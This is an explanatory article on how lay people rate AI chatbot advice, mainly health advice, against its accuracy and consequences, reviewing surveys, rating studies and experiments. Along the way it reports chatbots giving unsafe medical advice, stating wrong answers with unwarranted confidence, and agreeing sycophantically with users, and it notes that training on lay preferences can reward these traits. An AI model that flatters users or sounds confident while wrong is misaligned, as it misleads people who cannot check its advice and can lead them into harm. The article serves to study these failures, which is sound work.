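# Lay Users' Ratings of AI Health, Legal and Financial Advice, Compared with Its Accuracy and Consequences

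## What is compared when people rate AI advice?

Many people now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions they might otherwise have taken to a doctor, a lawyer or a financial adviser. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write answers in ordinary language. Most of the people asking are lay users, meaning they have no professional training in the field they are asking about. To learn what lay users think of the answers, researchers and companies usually collect ratings, which are users' own judgements of an answer or a conversation, such as scores for helpfulness, trust, satisfaction or empathy. Lay users tend to rate chatbots well, but these ratings don't measure whether the answers were correct or what people did with them.

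### How many people ask

Data on how often people ask AI for advice are best for health. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced in July that more than 300 million people a week ask the chatbot health questions (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). In January the company had reported that health care accounted for more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide and that over 40 million people asked about it every day (*AI as a Healthcare Ally*, 2026). For money and entitlements, the nearest figure covers only health insurance, at 1.6 to 1.9 million questions a week (Axios, *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care*, 2026).

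In US polls, users report the same habit. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, polled 2,480 adults in May and found that 29% use AI tools for health information or advice at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. A month after that poll, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 adults for the Pew Research Center. They found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and that 15% of all adults use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor, where a wrong answer could do the most damage.

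### From the answer to the outcome

In a hypothetical case, Ruth, who is 52, is carrying a box upstairs when she gets a headache that reaches full force within a minute. This can mean bleeding around the brain, and she should call an ambulance, but she messages a chatbot first. Five things then follow in order: the accuracy of the advice, Ruth's rating of it, her understanding of it, her decision, and the outcome. Any of the last four can go wrong even when the one before it goes right.

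Advice accuracy is how well the advice agrees with the judgement of qualified experts or with an agreed reference answer, which here is the ambulance. Advice can be inaccurate because Ruth leaves something out. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a randomised experiment in which 1,298 people worked through written cases. One volunteer called the pain a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, replied that it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room, which could have killed a real patient.

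Suppose instead that Ruth mentions how suddenly the pain came, and the chatbot's whole answer is that she should call an ambulance now. She may still give it two stars out of five, because it frightened her and offered no sympathy. The advice was right and the rating was a poor guide to it. (The opposite happens too, when a warm and detailed answer about migraine earns five stars.)

Ruth may also rate an accurate answer highly but misread it. Suppose the answer lists seven possible causes in 400 words, with migraine first and the advice to call an ambulance near the end. She finds it thorough and concludes that she probably has a migraine.

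Even people who understand the advice may not follow it. Ruth might understand that she should call an ambulance but wait because she dreads the bill or because the pain eases after twenty minutes. Researchers use the term "disposition" for the level of care a person chooses, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Choosing less urgent care than the case needs is under-triage, and choosing more urgent care is over-triage.

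Finally, Ruth can do everything right and still die of the bleed, or stay at home against good advice and wake up well, since sudden headaches often have harmless causes. One person's outcome is therefore very weak evidence of how good the advice was. To judge advice by its outcomes, researchers need to follow many people and compare them with similar people who did not use the chatbot.

### Who measures what

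Users' ratings depend a good deal on how the question is worded. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% of the chatbot health users in the Pew survey called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not too or not at all helpful. But in a Pew poll released in April 2026, only 18% of users rated the health information they got from chatbots as very or extremely accurate, Healthcare Dive reported. Users rate helpfulness and accuracy differently, so a study that collects only helpfulness ratings does not show how accurate users think the advice is.

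To measure understanding, researchers have to ask people what the answer meant, for instance by having them restate the advice in their own words. Readability formulas are easier to use, but they score only the text. Decisions are easier to observe in an experiment, where researchers can compare each participant's final choice with the reference answer. The share of participants who choose correctly is called decision accuracy. Outside experiments, the evidence is mostly self-reported. In a Gallup poll, 14% of people who had recently used AI for health information said it had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30 days. Some of those visits were presumably unnecessary, but the poll doesn't show which.

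Hospital records, court files, bank statements and symptom questionnaires contain outcomes, but they seldom include what a chatbot advised. Individual cases are sometimes reported. According to Alberta Doctors' Digest, a 60-year-old man arrived at an emergency department insisting that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had bought sodium bromide, an industrial salt, after ChatGPT suggested it as a substitute for table salt. Such a case shows that harm can happen but not how often, because nobody knows how many people received similar advice and ignored it, or how many were harmed without anyone looking at their chat history.

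Experts judge the accuracy of advice. For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues assembled 222 questions on internal medicine, women's health and children's health of the kind people type into a search engine, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" Between September and December 2024 they entered each question, with nothing added, into the public versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Fifteen physicians judged the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They rated an answer "acceptable" if it met the standard of a written answer from a board-certified specialist, and "problematic" if it fell short.

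The share of problematic answers was 21.6% for Claude, 27.5% for Gemini, 31.5% for GPT-4o and 43.2% for Llama. Physicians marked between 5% (Claude) and 13.5% (GPT-4o) of answers as unsafe, meaning that a patient who acted on them could come to harm. Several answers recommended giving babies water, which can kill young infants. The most common fault, and the one that would hurt Ruth, was answering without first asking questions. Only one physician judged each question, so each verdict depends on that physician's strictness. No doctors answered the same questions, so the figures do not show whether a patient would have done better by writing to a clinic.

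OpenAI has since made that missing comparison with a newer model. For *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians answered representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared their answers with the models' answers, reviewing 3,500 in all. The panel rated the answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users received from May 2026, higher than the physicians' answers and found that the model missed fewer warning signs.

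Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the full ChatGPT histories, up to February 2026, of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The histories contained 15,555 health conversations. An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, and each conversation received the score of its lowest-rated answer. The share of conversations scoring 3 or less, which the researchers counted as high-risk, ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan. That share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points when the judge also saw what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. The high-risk share increased from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries, though GPT-5.2 did better in India and Nigeria.

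These two results are compatible because the physicians' panel compared answers with what doctors write, while the AI judge applied a fixed standard to whatever people had typed. GPT-5.5 was also released after the last of the donated conversations. The rise across model versions is weaker evidence than it looks, since users chose what to ask each model and may have asked later ones harder questions. The scores measure only the risk of harm, since no clinician checked them.

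The measured rate of problematic answers depends as much on the questions as on the model. In a February 2025 audit, researchers gave five chatbots 50 prompts designed to push them towards misleading advice and rated 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, according to Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice*. The result doesn't show how often chatbots give problematic answers to ordinary questions.

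A model's answers can differ depending on whether questions are sent through the chat window or the programming interface. Most evaluators use the programming interface, because copying answers out of the chat window by hand is slow. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patient questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 both ways. With GPT-5.3, the chat window gave longer answers (377 words against 268) that were easier to read and had more headings and emojis. With GPT-5.4, the differences in readability and formatting reversed. The clinical content varied much less, so the choice of route should affect measures of accuracy less than ratings, since lay readers notice length, tone and layout first.

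### Four ways to study the chain

In the simplest design, people read single answers and score them. Draelos and colleagues used physicians as raters, and other researchers use lay people, often mixing chatbot answers with human ones. This design is inexpensive, and raters don't have to act on the advice.

A randomised vignette experiment tests how AI advice affects people's decisions. Each participant reads a vignette, a written case to treat as their own situation, and is randomly assigned to use a chatbot or to join a control group that does the same task without one, often with ordinary internet search. Everyone then chooses a disposition, meaning what care to seek, if any, and the researchers compare the groups. The case is written in advance, so the researchers know the right answer. However, participants are not in pain and do not face the costs of their choice, such as an ambulance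 bill.

Trials avoid that artificiality by assigning patients or clients with a current problem to use a chatbot or not, then following them. These trials take time, and models change quickly. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May.

Observational records, such as donated chat logs or medical files, show what people do when no researcher is directing them. They have no control group, so a researcher who finds that chatbot users fared worse cannot easily tell whether the chatbot caused this or whether sicker people were more likely to use it.

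| Design | Advice accuracy | Rating | Understanding | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of single answers | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No | No |
| Randomised vignette experiment | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Trial with real patients or clients | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Observational records | Yes | Rarely | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |

Most of the research falls near the top of this table. In *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, Wang, RW and colleagues (2026) reviewed 286 studies that had appeared by July 2025. Of these, 52 involved no people, and 85 involved people only to rate the chatbots' output or provide a comparison for it. The other 149 studied people as participants, with a median of 101 participants per study. The reviewers concluded that the evidence comes mainly from evaluations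 of output and from what people report about themselves.

### Preferring AI answers and telling good ones from bad

Rating studies have found that people prefer AI answers to human ones and that people cannot tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones. Writers often confuse these two findings. The second concerns discrimination, the extent to which people rate accurate advice higher than inaccurate advice.

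Suppose lay raters score answers out of ten without knowing who wrote them. They give the chatbot's accurate and inaccurate answers 8 each, but give doctors' accurate answers 6 and their inaccurate answers 4. If there are equal numbers of each kind of answer, the raters prefer the chatbot by three points, 8 against 5. Their discrimination, the gap between their scores for accurate and inaccurate answers, is two points for the doctors and zero for the chatbot. A researcher who reported only the averages would miss that raters scored the chatbot's inaccurate answers as highly as its accurate ones, which matters more to Ruth than the preference.

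If the chatbot's answers are better, as the physicians' panel judged GPT-5.5 Instant's to be, then lay users who favour them are right on average, whatever their reasons. But a user who receives a bad answer still needs to be able to tell that it is bad. To test this ability, researchers must include answers they know to be wrong, but a comparison of chatbots with doctors may not include any.

In its May survey, KFF found that 56% of adults were confident they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot, as were 69% of those who used AI for health at least monthly. These figures measure people's confidence in their own judgment, so they can't replace a test of that judgment. *But it sounded confident*, a study of users' medical decisions, describes the aim as trust calibration, meaning that users should trust a chatbot enough to consider its advice but remain critical enough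 to check it when it may be wrong.

Developers also use ratings of this kind to train models. They usually show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and fit a second model that predicts those preferences. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. This score is called the reward signal, and if the raters cannot tell accurate advice from inaccurate, training will reinforce whatever else they liked. Experts can judge the answers instead. Physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers for OpenAI, which turns their comments into rubrics, or lists of criteria for marking answers.

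## Can lay people tell accurate advice from inaccurate advice?

On the evidence so far, lay people rate accurate medical answers slightly higher than inaccurate ones, but they also accept most of the inaccurate ones. The most direct test is an MIT Media Lab study by Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), which concluded that people find AI answers as valid as doctors' answers even when the AI answers are poor. NEJM AI later published it as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), but the data support a weaker claim than either title makes.

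### The MIT experiments

The researchers took 150 questions and their answers from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer patients' questions. They had GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, answer the same questions. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". An answer counted as high-accuracy if at most two of them chose "Maybe" and none chose "No". Of the AI answers, 56% were high-accuracy and 44% were low-accuracy.

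One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The HealthTap doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but was "not guaranteed" to. A reader without medical training would see nothing wrong with that sentence.

The researchers used 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. They recruited about 100 people online for each of three experiments, and each person read ten answers drawn at random. In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. This result is only about authorship, and someone who can't recognise AI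 writing may still notice bad advice.

The second experiment tested that by having 96 people rate the answers without knowing who had written them, while imagining that they had asked their own doctor the question. The last column of the table gives the p-value for the gap in ratings between high-accuracy and low-accuracy AI answers, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference.

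| Judgement | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors | p, high against low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% | 0.12 |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 | 0.16 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 | 0.18 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 | No direct test |
| Would need to search for more (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.88 | 3.94 | No direct test |
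| Would seek medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 | No direct test |

Shekar and colleagues emphasize the comparison with doctors. Participants rated high-accuracy AI answers above the doctors' answers on validity, trust and completeness, by margins unlikely to be due to chance. They also rated low-accuracy AI answers slightly above the doctors' answers, but those differences could easily be due to chance. The doctors' answers were a low standard for comparison, because HealthTap replies are short and often careless. One doctor spent most of the reply repeating the patient's question. The comparison therefore shows which answers people prefer, not whether they can tell accurate advice from inaccurate advice.

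In their supplement, the researchers directly compared ratings of high-accuracy and low-accuracy AI answers and found no significant difference in validity, trust or completeness. But participants gave the accurate answers better scores on all three questions, were more willing to follow them and felt less need to check them. Based on the p-value, the true gap in trust could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to a little over 0.4 points. The gap between high-accuracy AI and doctors, which the researchers treated as real, was 0.41. Thirty answers of each kind are too few to show whether the gap between accurate and inaccurate answers is that large or whether people can't tell them apart at all.

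The third experiment had a different purpose, but it also offers evidence on this question. The researchers told 100 new participants that the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI, assigning each person one label at random. Under every label, participants called 95% or 96% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, compared with 86% to 90% of the low-accuracy ones. Both experiments used the same 60 AI answers, so this repeats the result with new readers but not with new advice. It makes chance variation among readers a less likely explanation for the gap.

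The label "low accuracy" also covers answers that may contain no error. The physicians' instructions defined "Maybe" as information that is open to debate or depends heavily on the situation. An answer that got three "Maybe" votes and one "Yes" went into the low-accuracy group, even though no physician marked it as inaccurate. Some participants who called such answers valid may have been right. The physicians did not score harm, so the researchers' warning that people would follow "potentially harmful" advice goes beyond what they measured. Their warning about unnecessary visits to the doctor also goes beyond their results, because willingness to seek medical attention did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer.

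### What an approval rate of 87% means

If the physicians sorted the answers correctly, lay people approved 95% of the accurate answers and 87% of the inaccurate ones, a difference of eight percentage points.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 440 are inaccurate, the same share as in the MIT sample. At the participants' rates, lay readers would approve 532 of the 560 accurate answers and 383 of the 440 inaccurate ones. Of the 915 approved answers, 42% would be inaccurate, compared with 44% of all the answers, so approval is almost no evidence that an answer is accurate. Rejection is better evidence of inaccuracy, since 57 of the 85 rejected answers would be inaccurate, but readers would reject so few answers that they would still approve most of the inaccurate ones.

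People either act on an answer or they don't, so it matters more that 87 in 100 readers accept an inaccurate answer as valid than that mean trust is slightly lower for inaccurate answers (4.06) than for accurate ones (4.26). That difference looks modest but sensible, and a company that compared two models on mean trust might be satisfied that the better one had won and miss this problem.

In this calculation, a better model lowers the share of inaccurate answers but doesn't change how often readers approve accurate or inaccurate ones. If only 5% of a chatbot's answers were inaccurate, 4.6% of the answers that readers approved would be inaccurate. Those readers would be far safer than GPT-3's, but only because the model was better. People may also be worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones when errors are rare, because they stop looking for them, but the MIT experiments didn't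 test this.

### What changes when people know the source

In the third MIT experiment, the "doctor" label raised trust in high-accuracy AI answers to 4.55, compared with 4.10 under either of the other two labels. For low-accuracy AI answers, trust was 4.09 with the "doctor" label, 3.93 with "AI" and 4.01 with "doctor assisted by AI", and these differences were not significant. Shekar and colleagues inferred that a trusted source raises trust only when the answer is also accurate, which would mean that people are better at telling accurate advice from inaccurate advice when they believe it comes from a doctor. But each label had only about 33 readers, and the researchers tested the labels separately for each kind of answer. Finding a significant effect for high-accuracy answers but not for low-accuracy ones does not show that the two effects differ.

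A larger experiment found that the label affected ratings by about the same amount whether ChatGPT or a physician had written the answer. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, analysed ratings from 1,454 people in the United States. Each person read one question from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors medical questions, with an answer from either ChatGPT or a physician. The researchers labelled the answer, truthfully or not, as written by a chatbot or a physician. The ChatGPT answers came from a study published in 2023.

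On a five-point scale, readers trusted ChatGPT's answers 0.82 points more than physicians' answers, whether they believed a physician or ChatGPT had written them. Believing that a physician had written an answer added 0.36 points for both kinds of answer, so ChatGPT answers that readers attributed to a physician scored highest, at 3.94. Ruben and colleagues kept only people who correctly recalled the stated author, so a label that people barely notice probably has a smaller effect. The researchers did not sort the answers by accuracy. Still, a label alone can add about a third of a point, so a trust score partly measures what people already think of doctors and chatbots.

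Physicians react to labels too, which bears on the accuracy groups in the MIT study. Three of the original four physicians, who knew which answers came from AI, also scored the HealthTap doctors' answers. Six other physicians scored the same material without knowing the source. On a scale from 3 to 9, the physicians who knew the source gave the AI answers a mean accuracy of 7.00 and the doctors' answers 8.12. Those who did not know gave 8.11 and 8.24, a difference that was not significant. The two groups scored the doctors' answers almost identically, so general strictness can't explain the first group's lower scores for the AI answers.

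The physicians who knew the source may have marked AI down unfairly, in which case some answers in the low-accuracy group were fine and the lay participants would look less gullible than the paper's title implies. Or knowing the source may have made those physicians check more carefully, while the second group of physicians missed fluently written errors, as lay readers do. These data can't show which explanation is right. Researchers would need independently confirmed errors, for example ones planted in the answers.

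### Newer models and other panels

GPT-3's answers in the MIT study averaged about 40 words and are very unlike what people read today. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had three models released in 2025 (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answer 30 r/AskDocs posts. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

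| Mean rating (1 to 5) | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: potential harm | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

Lay people's trust ratings put the models in the same order as physicians' accuracy scores, but with much smaller gaps. The best and worst models were 0.54 points apart on accuracy and only 0.15 apart on trust. Lay people's ratings differed more widely, by 0.71 points, on whether an answer gave clear steps to take. They also found the most accurate model's answers the hardest to understand.

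A model's average doesn't show whether people trusted its more accurate answers more, so Afolabi and colleagues also calculated the correlation between trust and accuracy across each model's 30 answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that trust and accuracy rose together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.03 for ChatGPT-5, 0.12 for Claude and 0.47 for Gemini, and only Gemini's was statistically significant. But 30 answers per model are too few to establish that people can judge Gemini's answers and not the others'. A correlation of 0.03 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.4, and 0.47 with one from about 0.1 to 0.7.

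The physicians also agreed with one another only moderately, as did the lay people, with reliability near 0.5 in both panels. With reliability that low, the correlation between the two panels' ratings would not be expected to go much above 0.5 even if their underlying judgements matched exactly, so Gemini's 0.47 is close to the highest this study could have found. The lay panel was well educated and young, with a mean age of about 25.

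The study contained little bad advice for lay people to detect. The physicians flagged an invented fact in only one of 450 judgements. The survey also defined trustworthiness for the lay raters by how an answer sounds ("reliable and believable"). The low correlations for two of the models are therefore some evidence that trust doesn't follow accuracy among fairly good answers, but little evidence of how lay people respond to dangerous ones.

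The largest set of paired expert and patient ratings comes from cancer care. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, had GPT-4 answer the patient messages from 4,257 written consultations with 17 oncologists in China in May and June 2024. Three oncologists judged the accuracy of the original answers and GPT-4's, and 20 people with cancer rated how much they trusted them.

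In consultations that called for a medical decision, such as a choice of treatment, the oncologists judged 96.9% of the chatbot's answers and 98.0% of the physicians' answers fully accurate. The patients rated 93.3% of the physicians' answers at least moderately trustworthy, but only 50.7% of the chatbot's. In consultations where patients wanted something explained, such as a scan result, they trusted the two almost equally. On decisions, the patients made the opposite mistake to the MIT participants, distrusting about half of the chatbot's answers although nearly all were accurate. They may have recognised how oncologists write, since all of them had exchanged messages with one. The oncologists found errors in 59 of the chatbot's 1,893 decision answers. Comparing patients' trust in those 59 with their trust in the rest would directly measure how well they tell accurate answers from inaccurate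 ones.

In a smaller American study, by contrast, 30 lay people were more satisfied with AI answers to patients' messages than with clinicians' answers, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. The study, *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, used 59 messages that patients had sent to clinicians, and answers that GPT-4 and a Stanford model produced between December 2023 and January 2024. Whether lay people favour chatbots thus depends on who they are and what they are asking about, so a preference measured in one group is a poor predictor of how well another group will spot errors.

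### When discrimination runs backwards

People can also trust wrong answers more than right ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment outside medicine that used questions chosen because fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered them correctly. When the AI gave an answer without explanation or sources, participants agreed with 78.2% of its wrong answers and 67.2% of its right ones. When the AI was wrong, they also decided faster and were more confident in their final choice.

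The researchers attribute this result to their choice of questions, and it surely would not hold for questions in general. But the same thing could happen with some health questions. If most people hold a mistaken belief, an answer that repeats it will sound right and an accurate answer will sound odd. For example, several chatbot answers in the study by Draelos and colleagues recommended giving water to babies, and a parent who already believes that babies need water in hot weather would probably find that advice sensible. Lay people may therefore be worst at telling accurate advice from inaccurate advice when a popular belief is dangerous.

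Omissions are also hard for lay people to notice. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) describes a test of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, against criteria written by physicians. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the summaries lost, and false statements for 11%. But physicians had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid for 2,065 questions, and 22.2% of the summaries for those questions contained at least one such claim.

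Omissions are harder for a reader to notice than false statements, because there is no statement to compare with what they already know. Every sentence in an answer about migraine might be true, and Ruth would still have no way of knowing that the AI should have asked how quickly her headache came on.

People may do better when researchers ask them to look for one particular fault instead of giving an overall score. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), lay people judged AI replies to users seeking emotional support, and two experts marked where the replies endorsed the user. By majority vote, the lay raters found 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked (60%), and they correctly identified 86% of the cases without it. In the MIT study, participants rejected 13% of the inaccurate answers and accepted 95% of the accurate ones. The two tasks differ too much to compare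 directly, and pooling votes helped the lay raters in the 2026 study, who hardly agreed with one another about endorsement as individuals.

Finding errors is difficult even for people with some expertise. *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study of advice about medicines, had a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert judge the same 70 ChatGPT answers. The beginner found false information in 45.7% of them, the advanced evaluator in 32.9% and the expert in 55.7%. All three preferred physicians' answers to ChatGPT's in at least 97% of cases, but they agreed much less about which answers contained errors.

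DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argue that users often can't learn from experience which answers to distrust, because fluent and confident writing gives no sign of an error. Someone wrongly reassured by a chatbot may never connect a late diagnosis with that conversation. If they gave the answer five stars that day, the rating would stay in the data as evidence of good advice.

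## Which features of an answer raise ratings without making it more accurate?

The lay people in the MIT study accepted 87% of the inaccurate answers, so they must have been judging by something other than accuracy. Length, fluency, confident tone and warmth are the obvious candidates, because a reader can notice them without knowing any medicine or law. To learn whether one of these features raises ratings by itself, researchers have to vary it while keeping accuracy the same, which the best-known comparison of a chatbot with doctors did not do.

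### Doctors and ChatGPT on Reddit

In 2023 Ayers and colleagues took 195 patients' questions from Reddit, each with a doctor's reply, and had ChatGPT answer them too. *Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models* recounts that licensed health professionals preferred ChatGPT's answers in 78.6% of 585 evaluations and scored them higher for quality and empathy. But no patients rated the answers. ChatGPT's answers were also much longer than the doctors', so the result can't show what the raters liked about them.

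Ruben and colleagues used 65 of these questions for their experiment on author labels, and their lay readers also found ChatGPT's answers more empathetic than doctors' (3.25 against 2.60 out of 5). Eleven research assistants, who did not know who had written each answer, scored the answers from 1 to 3 on thirteen features. The widest gap was in how hurried the writer seemed, at 2.42 for doctors and 1.11 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's answers also had more structure and acknowledged the patient's feelings more. But they also contained more medical information and more encouragement to follow up, so readers who preferred them may have been responding to their content as well as their manner.

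Doctors' forum replies are also a weak standard of comparison. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* compares newer models with doctors on Reddit questions. Assessors rated Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers favourably more than 90% of the time in nine of ten areas. At least 45% of their ratings of the doctors' replies were unfavourable in nine of ten areas. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, physicians did better on difficult medication questions from health professionals, and evaluators found false information three to eight times as often in ChatGPT's answers as in the physicians'.

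### Length

A long answer looks like it took effort and knowledge. That is a reasonable inference when a person wrote it, since someone who knows little about a subject usually struggles to fill a page on it. But a language model can write 100 words supporting a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of length while keeping the answer the same. Nature Machine Intelligence published the paper in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025). They put exam and trivia questions to GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, then had each model justify its original answer at three lengths. The long version had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short version 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. Then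 179 people estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. Both effects are well supported. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a real difference and no difference, was 25 for long against short explanations and over 100 for short against none.

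Longer explanations did not help people spot errors. Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination as the chance that a person gives a correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one, so 0.5 means guessing. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the evidence favoured no difference. Longer explanations did make participants more confident in both right and wrong answers. These were quiz questions, so participants had no health or money at stake. But they knew too little to check the answers, as do most people who ask a chatbot about chest pain.

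The medical evidence on length is only correlational. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that in head-to-head comparisons of clinical answers, the winning answers were systematically longer, and preference was negatively associated with scores on safety-critical criteria. Longer answers may differ from shorter ones in other ways that explain the preference.

The evidence conflicts on whether longer answers are more accurate. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites research in which verbose answers were often less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found the reverse, with the error rate falling by 0.32 percentage points for every 100 extra characters. Even if that holds generally, an answer would need to be about 300 characters longer to be one percentage point less likely to be wrong,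 which is too weak a link for readers to judge accuracy by length.

People can also prefer a chatbot's answers when those answers are short, as lay people in the MIT study did with GPT-3's. Researchers can rule out length as an explanation by matching it. In *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) asked ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human provider had. They studied whether patients could tell the two apart and how much patients trusted chatbots, but not which answers were better.

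### Fluency

A fluent answer is grammatical, well organised and easy to follow, and its reasons seem to lead to its conclusion. A muddled explanation from a human adviser is a fair sign that the adviser doesn't understand the problem, but chatbots seldom give muddled explanations, even when their answers are wrong.

Fluency is hard to vary by itself, since making an answer clumsier usually changes its length or content too. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that add an explanation to an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. When a wrong answer came with an explanation, 17.2% of participants' final answers were correct, fewer than when it came without one. Explanations also made people more confident, raised their ratings of the response and made them less likely to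 ask a follow-up question. In addition, 28 participants wrote that they had answered differently from the AI when it gave no explanation.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) describes a similar problem in fact-checking. People who judged claims without help were mostly guessing, and their confidence was appropriately low. With explanations or retrieved passages to read, they became more confident, and their confidence averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong.

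Clear writing is useful because Ruth is less likely to misread an answer that starts by telling her to call an ambulance, and she would be right to rate that answer highly for clarity. But a single helpfulness score mixes clarity with accuracy, so an equally clear answer telling her to rest could earn the same score.

### Confident tone

When people talk to each other, someone who says "I'm not sure" usually knows less than someone who says "I'm sure", and people stop believing an adviser who is often confidently wrong. But a chatbot's tone may be unrelated to how likely its answer is to be right. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that language models systematically fail to express their uncertainty, so people rely too much on their wrong answers.

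Steyvers and colleagues varied tone in the same experiment as length. For example, when asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered velocity. Depending on the version, the explanation began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Participants' confidence fell with each step down in stated certainty, with Bayes factors above 100 for every model. The researchers used all three tones for both right and wrong answers, so people were responding to a cue unrelated to accuracy.

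Unlike length, tone can be made informative. A model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer, separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well in this study, with discrimination of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. When Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed only the cases where the stated certainty matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' true accuracy.

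Participants' own answers to the questions did not improve, however. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one they were right less often (33%) than the model had been (39%). They probably knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Honest uncertainty could help more in real use, because someone asking about a headache can take the chatbot's doubt as a reason to call a doctor, an option the quiz did not offer. Nobody tested that, and the matching was a simulation on data the researchers had already collected.

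### Warmth and agreement

An answer can use warm wording, such as sympathy, praise or emojis, or it can agree with what the user believes or has done. Researchers call excessive agreement and flattery sycophancy. Readers may take friendly wording as a sign that an adviser means well. Agreement is more dangerous, because people who cannot check an answer often compare it with what they already think, and it seems accurate if it matches.

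*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiments on AI agreeing with users. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a personal dispute from a Reddit forum, in the role of someone the forum's users had judged to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions, in a warm or neutral style. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a model that either agreed or disagreed with them.

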